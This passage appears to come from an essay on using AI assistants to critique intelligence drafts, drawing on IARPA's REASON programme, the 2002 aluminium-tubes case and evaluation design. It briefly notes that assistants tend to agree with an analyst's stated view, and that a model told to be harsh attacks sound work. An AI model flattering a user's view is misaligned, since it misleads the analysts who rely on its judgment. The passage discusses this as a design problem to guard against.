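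Lee and colleagues measured how people felt and had no right answer to score decisions against, so they can't say whether the groups decided well. But the senior members of the groups discounted the machine for the same reason people discount an appointed advocate: no one presented the objection as their own view. The CIA officer who doubted Curveball in 2002 would probably have gained nothing by passing her doubts through a chatbot, but software that found two more colleagues who shared them might have helped her more.

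### Checking drafts against the standards

The CIA's plan to have AI compare drafts with tradecraft standards would make criticism routine. The most serious public attempt to develop such a tool is REASON, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency that serves US intelligence. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) gives Curveball as an example of what the agency hopes to prevent. The software would read an analyst's draft, point out evidence the analyst had missed and identify which alternative explanation had the most support, but it would not write the report.

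IARPA planned nearly four years of work, with an independent team testing the results. GovCon Wire's *IARPA, Army Issue BAA on Intelligence Analysis Report Program* describes three phases, with about 20 problems in each testing cycle. Each problem consists of a draft report and the question it was meant to answer. The design is sensible, but no results appear to be public, and no one seems to have published an experiment on how well models check drafts against Directive 203. Air University warns that the same input to a model can produce different output, so the same draft might pass one check and fail another.

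The directive may also be an unreliable measure of good analysis. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* examines whether the directive's standards can measure the quality of reasoning, using problems that contain all the information needed to solve them. A report on the tubes could describe its sources, state its confidence, mention rockets as an alternative and still reach the wrong conclusion. If managers judge drafts by a model's score, analysts will learn to include the sentence about alternatives that raises the score.

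*Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examines how the US Air Force could use AI to make sense of intelligence. It analyses the risks of a hypothetical system, so it doesn't show whether AI criticism works. According to the report, older software that follows explicit rules remains useful. Such software could check a draft's use of the official probability terms more consistently than a language model would. The report also warns that analysts are tired of new tools, and recommends choosing only those that fit the way people already work.

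### Why replaying Iraq proves little

One test is to give an assistant the evidence from 2002 and see whether it objects to the judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (WMD). An April 2026 article in Small Wars Journal claims that an AI "Chief Skeptic" using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) would have "systematically dismantled the case for WMD in Iraq". A current model might well do so, because its training data contain the WMD Commission's report. Anyone writing in 2026 also knows the outcome, and can easily name the hypothesis that the skeptic should have raised.

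Forecasting researchers have met the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used predictions that models made in 2025 about questions settled between 2019 and 2025, and it acknowledges that answers may have leaked into the training data. *AI forecasting in 2026* is sceptical of claims that models have matched top human forecasters when those claims rest on questions that were already settled, and it treats live tournaments as better evidence. An agency could run a similar live test by having assistants criticise current assessments, storing the criticism and scoring it when the facts come out. This is the soundest method, but it could take years.

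Disguised cases are quicker. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a study of cybersecurity investigations, removed cues from its material that might make a model recall a memorised answer. Zhong and colleagues mostly used recent documents and had software check that the edited versions didn't give away the conclusion. Changing the country's name would not disguise the tubes case, because the 81-millimetre rockets and the centrifuge dispute would still identify it. The testers would have to change the weapon, the material and the numbers while keeping the logic the same. They could then ask the model which real event the case resembles, and discard the case if it answers correctly.

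The test cases must also include judgments that were right. Inquiries write long reports about failures, and an assistant that objected to everything would get full marks on a test built only from those reports. Suppose 10 of an agency's 100 assessments are seriously wrong, and an assistant objects to 8 of those and to 30 of the 90 sound ones. It has caught most of the errors, but only about one in five of its objections is justified, and analysts might soon stop reading them.

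### Who sees what first, and who has to reply

An assistant that reads a draft to criticize it also learns what the analyst thinks. An agency can use two separate conversations to get the assistant's own answer before it sees the analyst's view. In the first, the assistant gets the files and a neutral question, and gives its answer. In the second, it gets the finished draft, without the author's name or any hint of what a director wants, and lists the draft's weakest points. Ming's results suggest that an analyst who already has a view should ask what would make it wrong, because the assistant is more likely to agree when asked whether the view is right.

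Someone also has to decide whether the assistant should criticize judgments only when asked. The people who most need criticism are the least likely to ask for it, and those who do ask may worry about how the request will look in the logs. Automatic criticism of every important judgment removes that worry. But the instructions need to let the assistant say it has no serious objection, because a model told to be harsh may attack sound work, as Balani and Panda found.

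An analyst can ignore even a good objection from an assistant, so agencies could require a named person to answer the most serious objection in writing, and send both the objection and the answer to the reviewer with the draft. In September 2002 the objection would have been that nobody had compared the tubes with the Italian rocket. The CIA's answer was that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. A reviewer who saw both would have had good reason to send the draft back.
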